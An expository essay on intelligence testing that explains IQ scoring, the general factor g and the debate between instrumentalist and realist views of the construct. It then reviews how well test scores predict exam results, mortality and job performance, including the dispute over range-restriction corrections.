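# Intelligence as a Predictive Construct: The Instrumentalist Case in Psychometrics and the Analogy to Mass

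## Test scores, g, and the difference between predicting and explaining

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century, and they do it well by the standards of their field. People who retake a good intelligence test a month later get similar scores. The scores predict performance at school much better than chance and, less accurately, performance at work. Yet psychologists do not agree on what the scores reflect. *Intelligence* (1996), a survey by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues for the American Psychological Association, reports that when two dozen prominent theorists were asked to define intelligence for a 1986 book, they gave two dozen somewhat different definitions. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a review published in 2025, still finds no consensus.

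Neisser and colleagues point out that research rarely starts from agreed definitions. They also note that critics of testing mostly accept that scores are stable and predict school achievement. The critics object that a concept of intelligence based only on test scores leaves out too much of the mind. Some defenders of the tests reply that a concept that predicts well has served its purpose, just as mass and gravity were useful in physics long before anyone could explain them. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of what a score is and how people arrive at it.

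### From answers to an IQ score

The first practical intelligence test came out of an administrative problem. In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission on the schooling of children who could not keep up in ordinary classes. The commission ruled that no child should go to a special class without an examination, but did not specify how to examine them. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a method, partly because doctors' diagnoses were so inconsistent. They cite a child who came to an asylum with four certificates reading imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. Their articles appear in English in Binet and Simon (1916), *The Development of Intelligence in Children*. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) aimed to establish a child's present level and expressly set aside its causes and any prognosis.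 The first test therefore came without a theory of what produced the results, and Binet declined to make the long-range forecasts for which later psychologists valued such tests.

A current descendant is the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), published in August 2024. It has twenty subtests in five areas: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory (holding and rearranging things in the mind) and processing speed. The overall score uses only seven of the twenty (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). In these seven, the person defines words, explains how two words are alike, builds a pattern out of blocks, finds the piece that completes a visual pattern, works out which weights would balance a scale, puts spoken digits in order, and copies symbols against the clock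 according to a key.

Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* gives several reasons for the publisher's choice of those seven, among them that the set predicts a variety of outcomes better than the alternative and relates more closely to general intelligence in the statistical sense. Test makers choose tasks partly because they predict well, so a test's predictive success is partly built in. That success is still a real achievement, since plenty of plausible tasks predict very little, but it is weaker evidence about the nature of the mind than it would be if the tasks had come from a theory and their predictive success had been a surprise.

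The number of right answers means little by itself. To give it a meaning, the publisher first tests a large sample of people who resemble the population. For the WAIS-5 that meant 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, with 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The examiner then compares a person's result with those of people of the same age. Two facts about the age group are enough for a simple version of the calculation: the average, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around the average. By convention the average becomes 100 and each standard deviation becomes 15 points:

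$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{person's result} - \text{average for the age group}}{\text{standard deviation for the age group}}$$

Suppose people in their late twenties average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone that age who scores 68 is one standard deviation above average, which gives an IQ score of 115. If the results follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of the age group score lower, so this person is at the 84th percentile. If an eighty-year-old woman also scores 68, and her age group averages 52 with the same standard deviation, she is two standard deviations above average and her IQ score is 130. In practice, test makers often find the percentile first and then assign the IQ score that this percentile would have on a bell curve, so the 84th percentile becomes 115 however the raw scores are distributed. About 95 percent of people score between 70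 and 130.

An IQ score thus gives a person's standing relative to others of the same age. A child who scores 100 at six and again at eighteen has learned a great deal in between, but has only kept pace with others of the same age. A score of 115 does not mean 15 percent more of anything than a score of 100. The name comes from "intelligence quotient", which was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, but testers stopped using that division long ago.

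### Correlation, the positive manifold and g

Claims that a score "predicts" something nearly always rest on a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If r is 0, knowing one measurement doesn't help in guessing the other, and if r is 1, the first determines the second exactly. A negative value means that high results on one go with low results on the other. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart on average, their two overall scores correlated at 0.93, which is what it means to say that a person will get "much the same score next month".

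The correlation between IQ scores and school grades is about 0.50, according to Neisser and colleagues. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that IQ scores can predict, which is about a quarter. The rest is associated with persistence, interest, teaching, family and many other factors, including measurement error. A pupil with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, should on average have grades half a standard deviation above average, near the 69th percentile. But the grades of pupils who all score 115 still spread about 87 percent as widely as the grades of pupils in general, and if both measurements follow the bell curve, about 28 in 100 of these pupils will get below-average grades. A correlation of this size is very useful for sorting thousands of applicants, though it predicts any one applicant's grades rather loosely.

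The statement "Intelligence accounts for a quarter of the variation in grades" is easy to misread as a causal claim. The arithmetic is symmetrical, so grades predict IQ scores exactly as well as IQ scores predict grades. Establishing which way the influence runs, or whether there is any, requires other evidence.

The most important correlations for the theory of intelligence are those among the tests themselves. The English psychologist Charles Spearman published an early table of them in *General Intelligence* (1904), comparing boys at a small preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell apart two nearly identical notes. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Boys who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, even when the measures had little visible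 connection. Only thirty-three boys gave complete results, and a table from one school would be weak evidence by itself today. But *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) notes that researchers have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, across many contexts, cultures and populations.

If a few hundred people each take twenty mental tests, a single weighted total can summarise each person's results surprisingly well, because scores on the tests all correlate positively. The tests that correlate most strongly with the rest get the most weight. The general factor, or g, is roughly this total, a statistical variable that summarises what the tests have in common. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) reports that g typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence tests. The rest reflects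 narrower clusters such as verbal or spatial ability, the individual tests, and error. An IQ score is a fair stand-in for g, but it describes one person's performance on one test, whereas g is derived from a pattern across many people that can't be found in a single person's answers.

*What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* (2017) explains that whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively, the best single composite must correlate positively with every one of them. This pattern of correlations, called the positive manifold, therefore guarantees a general summary variable such as g. The size of g is an empirical matter and could have been different, but its appearance adds nothing to the correlations themselves.

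Spearman concluded that "there really exists a something" that the separate abilities share, but in the same paper he declined to discuss its nature, adding the proviso "if it be mental at all". Later researchers have proposed various interpretations of g, and Neisser and colleagues list four: a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, a general capacity for abstract reasoning, and an index of how fast the nervous system works. All four are compatible with Spearman's table. Neisser and colleagues write that the hierarchy of abilities with g at the top "is consistent with, but does not prove" the idea that a common factor underlies the correlations, since other influences, such as education, might make separate abilities rise and fall together.

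The distinction between predicting and explaining helps reconcile two seemingly contradictory accounts of g. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) describes the existence of g as now largely undisputed, citing factor analysis and genetic research. *Binet's Error* (2017) describes a near century-long dispute over whether g is real or a statistical artefact. If "g exists" means that test scores correlate and that one variable summarises them well, the first description is right. If it means that a single thing in people produces the correlations, factor analysis cannot settle the question, because the same correlations would appear whether or not such a thing existed.

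### Three questions about one score

A barometer illustrates the difference between predicting and explaining. When its reading falls sharply, a storm often follows, and sailors could act on that without knowing any physics. But the reading does not cause the storm, and forcing the needle back to "fair" would not prevent it. Both the reading and the storm depend on a change in air pressure.

A barometer reading forecasts storms fairly well. It measures air pressure, which varies with passing weather systems and with height, so the needle drops when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, even on a cloudless day. A climber who knew only the forecasting rule would expect a storm at every summit. The rule works well at sea level, but to see why it fails higher up, the climber needs to know what the barometer measures and what makes its readings vary.

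The same three questions apply to an IQ score: whether it predicts anything, what it measures, and what causes people to differ in it. Each requires a different kind of evidence. Prediction is the simplest to check. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the procedure, which requires no view about what is going on in anyone's head. The investigator picks an outcome, gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. When the outcome comes later than the test, that correlation is the test's predictive validity.

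Explaining what an IQ score measures is harder than using it to predict, and more correlations do not necessarily help. People with higher scores tend to need less time to judge which of two briefly shown lines is shorter. One analysis of the research put the correlation at −0.30, or −0.55 after correction for measurement error. Some researchers take this to mean that intelligence depends on the efficiency of the brain. Neisser and colleagues ask whether efficient nerves make people intelligent or whether intelligent people find quicker ways to do the task, and they leave the question open. Identical scores can also have different causes. Two children may both score 85, one after missing two years of school and the other after excellent teaching. A forecast based only on their scores would be the same for both, but the school may need to help them in different ways.

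The barometer is an imperfect comparison in two ways. First, it shows only that something can predict an outcome without causing it. Whatever an IQ score reflects may well help to cause good grades, and most people would find it strange if quickness at reasoning made no difference to learning. Second, a barometer reading has no effect on the weather, whereas universities and professional schools consider test scores in admissions, and many occupations admit only people who have passed through those schools. Some of the link between scores and careers comes from this selection.

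### Construct, instrumentalism, realism

Psychometricians call intelligence a construct, meaning a property that scientists posit and infer from observations but do not observe directly. An examiner sees a person's answers, how they arrange blocks and how long they take. Anxiety is also a construct.

Instrumentalism is the view that a scientific concept should be judged by its usefulness, above all in prediction, and need not name anything real. For an instrumentalist, saying that someone has an IQ of 115 is a compact way of stating what to expect of them. Realism is the view that a successful concept refers to something that exists and produces the observations. For a realist, the person gave more right answers because of something about them, and the answers are a sign of it.

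Psychologists take both realist and instrumentalist positions on g, and some move between them. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023) quotes a frequently repeated judgement that g is "arguably the most important construct in all of psychology". The reasons given are that g turns up in every mental test and predicts so much, which are instrumentalist reasons even when a realist gives them. Realism is nonetheless the predominant view among people who write about the theory of psychological measurement. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, traces it to a reaction against an earlier school that tied a concept's meaning to the procedure for measuring it, so that intelligence would be whatever the tests test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), argue that statistical models in which a hidden variable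 underlies the scores make consistent sense only if that variable is real.

An instrumentalist and a realist will both expect a pupil with an IQ of 115 to get somewhat above-average grades, and they will be wrong equally often. They can agree on every published predictive correlation and still disagree about whether the score measures one thing, several things, or nothing that deserves a name. The correlations also don't explain why one pupil scored 115 and another 95.

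## The argument that usefulness is enough

Hardly anyone has set out the instrumentalist case in full. Psychologists have argued for it in fragments since the 1920s, and the fragments fit together roughly as follows:

1. A scientific concept earns its place by its usefulness, above all by the predictions that it makes possible.
2. Intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, predicts school results, performance at work and other outcomes that people care about.
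3. Physicists used mass, gravity and temperature with great success before anyone could explain them, so a concept can be both useful and scientific while nobody knows what lies behind it.
4. Therefore intelligence is a legitimate scientific concept, even though psychologists do not agree on what it is.

Premise 2 depends on evidence and premise 3 on history. The history is meant to support premise 1, because if physicists let usefulness decide, it should be safe for psychologists to do the same. *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008) quotes John Carroll, a leading expert on the statistics of mental tests, making this comparison. He held that factors help to explain what people do on tests, "much as abstractions such as gravity, mass, distance, and force" help in physics.

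The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which people have read in at least three ways. On an operational reading, the procedure for measuring intelligence defines the word, so once a test exists there is nothing further to ask about what intelligence is. On a fictionalist reading, g is a calculating device like the average family with 1.9 children, and asking what g is in the brain makes as little sense as asking where the average family lives. On an agnostic reading, g may well be something real, but psychologists can use it before they find out whether it is.

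### Intelligence as what the tests test

The operational version has a famous slogan, "intelligence is what the tests test", which the Harvard experimental psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Results from the American army's wartime testing had just alarmed the public by putting the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen. Boring thought that both critics and testers had read far too much into the word "intelligence". He would have preferred a more technical term, admitted that his definition was narrow, and meant it to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

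Boring said that intelligence is whatever the tests measure, but he began extending this slogan within a few paragraphs. He reported that the separate tests in a battery correlate less with one another than one whole battery does with another. He inferred that each test draws on a special ability and on a factor common to all of them. He compared the common factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and a special ability to a machine that puts the power to use. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and Boring took this to mean that they had mastered their profession relatively late. None of this follows from the slogan, which gives no reason to expect two tests to measure the same thing. Boring used the slogan as a starting point, though others have quoted it as a final answer.

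Four years later the physicist Percy Bridgman generalized the idea. He was reacting to Einstein, who had shown that physicists took for granted a notion of simultaneity that no procedure could measure. Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. A surveyor who measures distance with a rod and an astronomer who measures it with light carry out different operations, so strictly speaking they have two concepts, even if both use the word "length" and get the same number wherever both methods apply.

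The philosopher Ned Block (1976), in *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis*, criticized operationism and fictionalism as doubtful doctrines that had helped to develop IQ tests and now played a large part in defending them. He objected that defining "intelligence" as what IQ tests measure does not settle whether the tests measure intelligence, because anyone can still ask whether people who adopt the definition are talking about the same quantity as people who have never heard of it. To show how little a definition achieves by itself, Block gave the example of defining a person's intelligence as the number of pounds a scale shows when the person stands on it. Weighing people is cheap, and the results are more repeatable than those of any mental test.

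An operationist can reply that IQ predicts school results and weight does not. But this makes prediction the test of whether a procedure measures intelligence, and it is a poor test. Suppose an index combining a pupil's marks from last year, attendance and parents' education predicted next year's marks better than an IQ score. By the standard of usefulness, a school should prefer the index, and perhaps it should. Nobody would conclude that the index is the better measure of the pupil's intelligence, because part of it is about the parents. People who apply the word "intelligence" to test scores rely on some earlier idea of what it includes, such as reasoning and understanding, and operationists introduced their definition to do without that idea.

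Borsboom and colleagues object that if the operations fix the concept, then different sets of questions define different concepts. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. On the operational view, a and b together measure one thing, and b and c together measure another, so the three cannot measure a single thing, and a psychometrician could not ask whether they do. The seven subtests behind the overall WAIS-5 score can form 120 different combinations of two or more, so that test alone would define 120 intelligences. Adaptive testing would make no sense either. A computer chooses each question based on earlier answers, so two people may see quite different questions and still receive scores on the same scale.

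Testers treat such combinations as roughly interchangeable because the scores correlate. An operationist who accepts that reason now defines intelligence by what many procedures share rather than by a single procedure, as Boring eventually did.

A definition of intelligence that cannot be refuted also has a drawback. In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the same test. If intelligence simply is the true score on an IQ test, then, as Borsboom pointed out in a later book that Hood quotes, the statement that IQ scores measure intelligence is true by definition. No study could support or contradict it, so it doesn't help a practical person find out whether a test is any good.

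### g as a calculating device

A fictionalist avoids these troubles by starting from the correlations among many tests instead of from any one test. In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew a distinction that clarifies the fictionalist's commitment. An intervening variable, in their terminology, only abbreviates a set of observed relations, so it cannot be wrong if the statements about those observations are right. A hypothetical construct has surplus meaning, because a researcher who uses one also supposes that some unobserved thing or process exists, and this may be false even if every observation so far agrees with it. A car's fuel consumption is an intervening variable, since it is only litres divided by kilometres. A leak in the tank is a hypothetical construct, since it would explain high consumption but a mechanic may look and find no leak.

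MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both concepts that summarize observations and concepts that posit something unobserved. They objected when psychologists introduced a concept as a harmless abbreviation and later reasoned as if it were a thing with effects of its own. A consistent fictionalist always treats g as a summary of test performance, like a car's fuel consumption, and never as a hidden cause, like a fuel leak.

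Hans Eysenck, one of the most widely read psychologists in Britain, often wrote like a fictionalist. In the 1953 chapter *What Do Intelligence Tests Really Measure?* he rejected as "quite false" the popular idea that scientists find lengths or intelligence already there in nature and then measure them. He argued that even height is a construct. A metal bar is longer in summer than in winter, and people make sense of the readings through a law about heat and expansion. Intelligence is likewise a concept that people "find useful in describing human conduct". Eysenck and David Fulker were blunter in the epilogue to their 1979 book, where they wrote that scientific concepts are human inventions and "are useful or useless; they cannot be true or false". Ward (1988) transcribed the epilogue for an online newsgroup in *Intelligence and IQ tests*. In 1988 Eysenck also used the words "useful" and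 "useless" in the title of a journal editorial on the concept of intelligence.

The metal bar is a poor example for this view, because the bar has some length in January and a slightly greater length in July, and the law of expansion describes how that length changes. Eysenck showed that measuring a length requires theory, but his conclusion that lengths do not exist apart from the theory doesn't follow.

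Eysenck did not keep to fictionalism himself, either. In the 1953 chapter, he explains away the many definitions of intelligence with a realist comparison to petrol. A politician might define petrol as the cause of trouble in the Middle East, a garage owner as what drives cars and a housewife as a stain remover, yet all three would be referring to the same stuff. Likewise, in the 1979 epilogue, Eysenck and Fulker assert that physiological structures underlie intelligence and that IQ tests measure it "only with a certain degree of inaccuracy".

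Borsboom and colleagues base much of their case for realism on the point that a conclusion can be inaccurate only if there is a truth for it to miss. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that John is more intelligent. Under psychometric theory, this conclusion may be mistaken, and psychologists can calculate the probability that it is. But it can be mistaken only if there is a true order for the psychologist to get wrong. They quote the psychometrician Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist." That is, only someone who thinks there is a fact of the matter can admit to being wrong about it.

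A fictionalist has an answer to this, because the error may lie between one observation and others like it. For the WAIS-5, with its retest correlation of 0.93, the usual formula for how widely one person's results would spread over many sittings gives

$$15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.93} \approx 4 \text{ points.}$$

Someone whose average over many sittings would be 108 scores between 104 and 112 about two times in three. If John gets 108 and Jane 105, a psychologist who ranks John higher may be wrong in the sense that the order could easily reverse on another day. This kind of error doesn't require anything hidden in either of them.

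This answer does not cover every kind of error, though. A girl who speaks the language of the test badly may score 85 every time she takes it, and on every other test in that language. Most psychologists would say that the scores understate her ability. The fictionalist can translate this only into a forecast, for example that she will score higher once she has learned the language. If she never learns it, the fictionalist has to explain what the claim was about. Perhaps it was about how she would have scored if she had learned it, but it is hard to explain why she would have scored higher without mentioning something about her.

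A further problem is how to weight the tests in a composite score. Borsboom and colleagues ask why someone who wants only a convenient summary should use the weights from factor analysis, which assumes a hidden variable. They hold that an instrumentalist cannot defend any set of weights over any other, but an instrumentalist can choose the weights that best predict the outcome in question. The best weights for predicting marks in mathematics will generally differ from the best weights for predicting sales figures, so a fictionalist who takes prediction seriously ends up with a different composite for each outcome. g may still be a good compromise among them, but it is then one convenient average among several, and the fictionalist has little reason left to treat it as anyone's intelligence.

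### Leaving the question open

Spearman had already taken a more careful position by 1927, insisting that g is "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", in a passage that Hood quotes at length. He wrote that he had defined g by where to find it, not by what it is like, much as a gambler can bet on a face-down card. He left the question of whether g deserves the name "intelligence" to later evidence.

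The place where he found it is precise enough to calculate. Suppose that four tests correlate only because each depends on one shared variable, and that their correlations with that variable are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between any two of the tests is then the product of their two figures, so tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72 and tests 3 and 4 at 0.42. Multiplying those gives 0.3024. Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives 0.63 × 0.48, which is again 0.3024, and the last possible pairing gives 0.54 × 0.56, the same number once more. In general,

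$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}.$$

Spearman defined g as whatever is common to the abilities that the tetrad equation connects. A psychologist can check whether the equation holds, and work out how strongly each test depends on g, without any idea of what g is. Spearman guessed that it was mental energy, but his definition did not depend on that guess. Hood points out that arrangements with more than one hidden cause can satisfy the same equation, so g may reflect more than one cause.

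Arthur Jensen, the American psychologist who led the revival of g, wrote in 1969 that intelligence, like electricity, is easier to measure than to define. He later came to think that his colleagues should drop the word "intelligence". Hood collects his later statements. In 1980 Jensen described g, at the level of observation, as only a mathematical transformation of the correlations among tests, and added that psychologists had no true theory of it. In 1998 he warned against talking about factors as things, but insisted that scientists may still investigate what causes them. Jensen suspended judgement about what g is, but he wanted an answer. In a 1994 article with Li-Jen Weng that Peterson discusses, he wrote that factor analysis "would have little value" in research on abilities if the factors did not correspond to something real.

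Cronbach and Meehl gave this attitude its fullest theory in 1955, seven years after Meehl had helped to distinguish abbreviations from hypothetical constructs. They held that to learn what a construct is, scientists must work out the laws in which it occurs. At least some of these laws must involve things people can observe, such as school marks, but others can connect the construct with further constructs, such as speed of learning or anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called this system of laws a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. The construct's meaning is vague when the network has few laws and becomes more definite as researchers add more.

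In a brief history, Hood places Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper in the operationalist period, when psychologists reduced intelligence to its correlations with other measures. That seems unfair, because Cronbach and Meehl treat a correct prediction as evidence for a claim about what a test measures, and a failed one as a sign that something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment. They use prediction to find out what a test measures, whereas Premise 1 makes prediction itself what finally matters.

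It is unclear whether someone can use the statistical models and stay neutral about g. In the standard model, test results depend on the hidden variable. In a summary such as socioeconomic status, the dependence runs the other way, since a person's status rises because their pay does, not the reverse. Borsboom and colleagues see no reason for psychologists to choose the standard model unless they believe that the ability exists and comes before the answers.

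Hood accepts only part of this, because he thinks that different uses of such a model require different beliefs. Choosing a model amounts to proposing a hypothesis, which people can test without believing it. The choice requires only what Hood calls minimal epistemic realism, the view that evidence could in principle justify claims about unobservable things. Using the model to predict which questions a person will answer correctly does not require even that. Estimating a person's ability, however, makes sense only for someone who believes that there is a true value to estimate. Suppose that Eka scores well above Nino, and the examiner infers that Eka is more intelligent and gives them both more tests to narrow the margin of error. If the examiner did not believe in a true value, the effort would be "perverse and arbitrary", in Hood's words. In his 2013 article, *Psychological Measurement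 and Methodological Realism*, he still counts both the choice of models and the estimation of ability among the activities that presuppose minimal realism. On his account, agnosticism is much better suited to an admissions officer who wants a forecast than to a clinician who reports the range in which a patient's true ability lies.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen defended suspended judgement in general in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he set out his position, constructive empiricism. Unlike the fictionalists, he thinks that a theory about electrons is literally true or false. But in his view, scientists can accept the theory without believing that it is true. They need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things is correct.

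Peterson brings this to psychometrics in reply to Hood. He argues that researchers who test a model with a hidden ability need only suppose that data can justify believing that the model fits. His example is a questionnaire about whether work satisfies people's psychological needs, with 1,200 respondents. By one rule of thumb all twelve questions belong in the model, and by another only six do. Both models pass the usual tests of fit. If a good fit justified believing that a model is true, a researcher would have reason to believe that both are true, although Peterson says they exclude each other. A researcher can believe that both fit without contradiction.

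The example is weaker than it looks. If the twelve-question model is true of all twelve questions, it is also true of any six of them, so a researcher could believe both models unless the shorter one includes a claim that the other six questions are irrelevant. Borsboom and colleagues, who are realists, give a better example. They note that a model in which people differ by degree on five personality dimensions can imply exactly the same averages, variances and correlations as a model in which people belong to six distinct types. Those models conflict, and a researcher cannot choose between them using only the data that factor analysis uses. They also cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins, the outcomes counted as answers to test questions, and a standard model of ability fitted the results perfectly. Hood can reply that other kinds of data might distinguish types from dimensions,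 or coin tosses from ability, and that "in principle" requires no more. But a psychologist who has only the correlations cannot justify insisting on realism.

Van Fraassen's empirical adequacy, however, is a much higher standard than usefulness. The barometer rule is useful even though it gives false forecasts on a mountain, and IQ scores are useful for predicting school grades in the same modest way. Anyone who relies on van Fraassen to defend g must also claim that the model will be right about results on new tests, in other populations and in later decades.

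The agnostic version is the strongest of the three, but it supports a narrower conclusion than step 4. Psychologists can use IQ scores for whatever the scores demonstrably predict without first settling what g is, and can treat a general ability as a hypothesis worth testing, but they are not justified in dismissing the question of what g is as pointless. Serpico reports in the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* that many advocates of the psychometric approach still care more about a model's usefulness than about whether it describes the mind accurately.

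Although Eysenck spoke of concepts as useful or useless, he was not satisfied with usefulness alone. In the 1953 chapter he judged the evidence quite sufficient for selection and prediction, but said that scientifically it "leaves much to be desired". Four decades later, *Clever measures* (Eysenck, 1995) described testing as an extremely successful practice but still "a technology without a sufficient scientific basis". He hoped that measurements of reaction time and of the brain's electrical responses would reveal a cause for differences in IQ, and perhaps provide a scale with a true zero. He thought the success of the tests had kept most psychologists from noticing that anything was missing.

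## What intelligence test scores predict, and how well

If a concept earns its place by what it predicts, the size of the predictions matters, and a bare correlation is hard to picture. Odds are easier. Take two people at random and bet that the one with the higher test score will also do better on some outcome. If both measures follow a bell curve, the bet wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

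with the arcsine in radians. (The gap between the two people's scores correlates with the gap between their outcomes at the same r, and the expression gives the chance that both gaps point the same way.) At r = 0 the bet is a coin toss. At r = 0.50, the usual figure for IQ scores and school grades, it wins two times in three.

### Examinations at sixteen

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national examinations, the GCSEs, at 16. They extracted g from the reasoning tests and a general factor of achievement from the examination results. The two factors correlated at 0.81, so of two children picked at random, the one with the higher g would also score higher on the achievement factor about 80 percent of the time.

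Much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.50 probably comes from the method. The 0.81 is a correlation between two general factors, which leave out most of the measurement error and whatever is specific to one test or subject. A single test score will predict a child's mark in a single subject less well. In mathematics, g accounted for 58.6 percent of the variation in results, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. It accounted for 48 percent in English and only 18.1 percent in art and design, though it made some contribution in all 25 subjects.

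English schools and employers often look for five or more GCSEs at grades A* to C. Among children with average g at age 11, 58 percent reached that mark, compared with 91 percent of those one standard deviation higher and 16 percent of those one standard deviation lower. The test can therefore predict the result confidently for children well away from the average, but hardly at all for those near it. Girls reached the mark more often than boys (61 percent against 50) although they had no advantage in g, so something the reasoning tests miss also matters for exam results.

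### Deaths over sixty-eight years

On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave the same 45-minute intelligence test to 94 percent of the schoolchildren born in 1936. Calvin, Batty and colleagues traced 65,765 of them through official records to the end of 2015, by which time 25,979 had died (*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, 2017).

The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates at the same age. A ratio of 0.75 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher, about 15 points, died at three quarters of the rate. The ratio was 0.72 for respiratory disease, 0.75 for coronary heart disease, 0.76 for stroke, 0.81 for injuries and 0.84 for dementia. For cancers unrelated to smoking it was 0.96, a very weak link. In *Childhood IQ and survival to 79*, Čukić, Brett and colleagues (2017) found a ratio of 0.80 for death from any cause in the same group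 of children, and the risk fell steadily as scores rose, across the whole range.

A ratio of 0.80 is a weak basis for predicting how long an individual will live. If it held throughout life, then of two people 15 points apart, the higher scorer would live longer with probability 1/(1 + 0.80), or about 56 percent. Across a whole population the difference is large, and it was found using scores from a single childhood test.

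### Job performance and the disputed correction

Psychologists disagree far more about how well scores predict job performance. For two decades the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reported this figure, which came from Hunter's analysis for the US Department of Labor of more than 32,000 workers in 515 jobs. The analysis used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that government employment offices gave to job seekers. The 0.51 applies to jobs of medium complexity, which make up more than 60 percent of American jobs. The figure was 0.58 for professional and managerial work and 0.23 for completely unskilled work.

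The correlation of 0.51 is an estimate, however. In the medium-complexity jobs, the observed correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28, and Hunter applied two corrections to get 0.51.

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to correcting for unreliable ratings. Supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings would correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36, an estimate of how well test scores would predict perfectly reliable ratings.

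The trouble is over range restriction. Suppose that a firm hires people partly on their test scores. The lowest scorers never join, so nobody finds out how they would have done, and the people who do join have scores too similar to predict much. The correlation among employees then understates how well the test would sort applicants. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the correlation among applicants is

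$$R = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}.$$

To see why, scale performance so that its variance among the employees is 1. Test scores account for r² of that variance and everything else for 1 − r². Among applicants the scores spread U times as widely, so the variance they account for grows to r²U² while the rest stays the same. The correlation among applicants is the square root of the scores' share of the new total. For example, with r = 0.25 and U = 1.5, the formula's numerator is 0.375 and its denominator is 1.038, so R is about 0.36. The formula holds only if an extra point on the test predicts the same gain in performance among the rejected applicants as among the employees, which can't be checked directly because nobody observed the rejected applicants at work.

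Hunter used a U of 1.5. With that value and 0.36, the formula gives 0.50, slightly below the 0.51 he reported. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) report in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* that Schmidt and others reanalyzed the data in 2008 with a newer correction and raised the figure for medium-complexity jobs to 0.62.

The result then depends on U, which Hunter could not measure directly. Calculating it requires applicants' scores, and about 80 percent of the GATB studies tested people who already had the job. Hunter instead pooled the workers from all the jobs and treated the spread of their scores as the spread among applicants. The standard deviation within a single job was only 0.67 of the pooled figure, which gives a U of 1.5.

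In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that so large a value was impossible in practice. The employers in these studies hired by methods other than the GATB, such as interviews, which narrow the spread of ability only to the extent that they correlate with it. The highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between ability tests and any other common hiring method was about 0.50. At that correlation, if a firm hires the top 30 percent of its applicants, its employees' test scores spread 0.90 as widely as the applicants' scores, so U is about 1.1. To reach Hunter's ratio of 0.67, the other method would have to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more, and even at 0.80 the firm would have to reject about 19 in 20 applicants.

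Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction. They also counted all jobs instead of only medium-complexity ones, and added 264 later GATB studies and two analyses of European research. The average fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Dropping the correction lowered it to 0.36, about three quarters of the fall, and the broader data account for the rest.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) soon challenged the reasoning in the same journal. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) objected that Sackett and colleagues had reasoned about how much range restriction there ought to be instead of measuring it. Employers often check a test on staff they hired with it, which narrows the range of scores. The range also narrows when weak performers leave, strong ones are promoted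 out of the job, and the best candidates turn down offers. The GATB manual lists the standard deviation for every sample, and Ones and Viswesvaran say that a quick analysis appears to confirm Hunter's values.

Both estimates could be right, because they compare employees with different groups of people. Hunter's 0.67 comes from comparing the workers in one job with the entire workforce, from labourers to engineers. A firm that needs a bookkeeper chooses only among the people who applied. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), defend the wider comparison on the ground that employment offices used the GATB to advise unemployed people, who could consider a very wide range of jobs. That is a fair point about careers advice, but it does not help a hiring manager, and Cucina and Hayes concede that nobody has a solid explanation for a ratio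 as low as 0.67.

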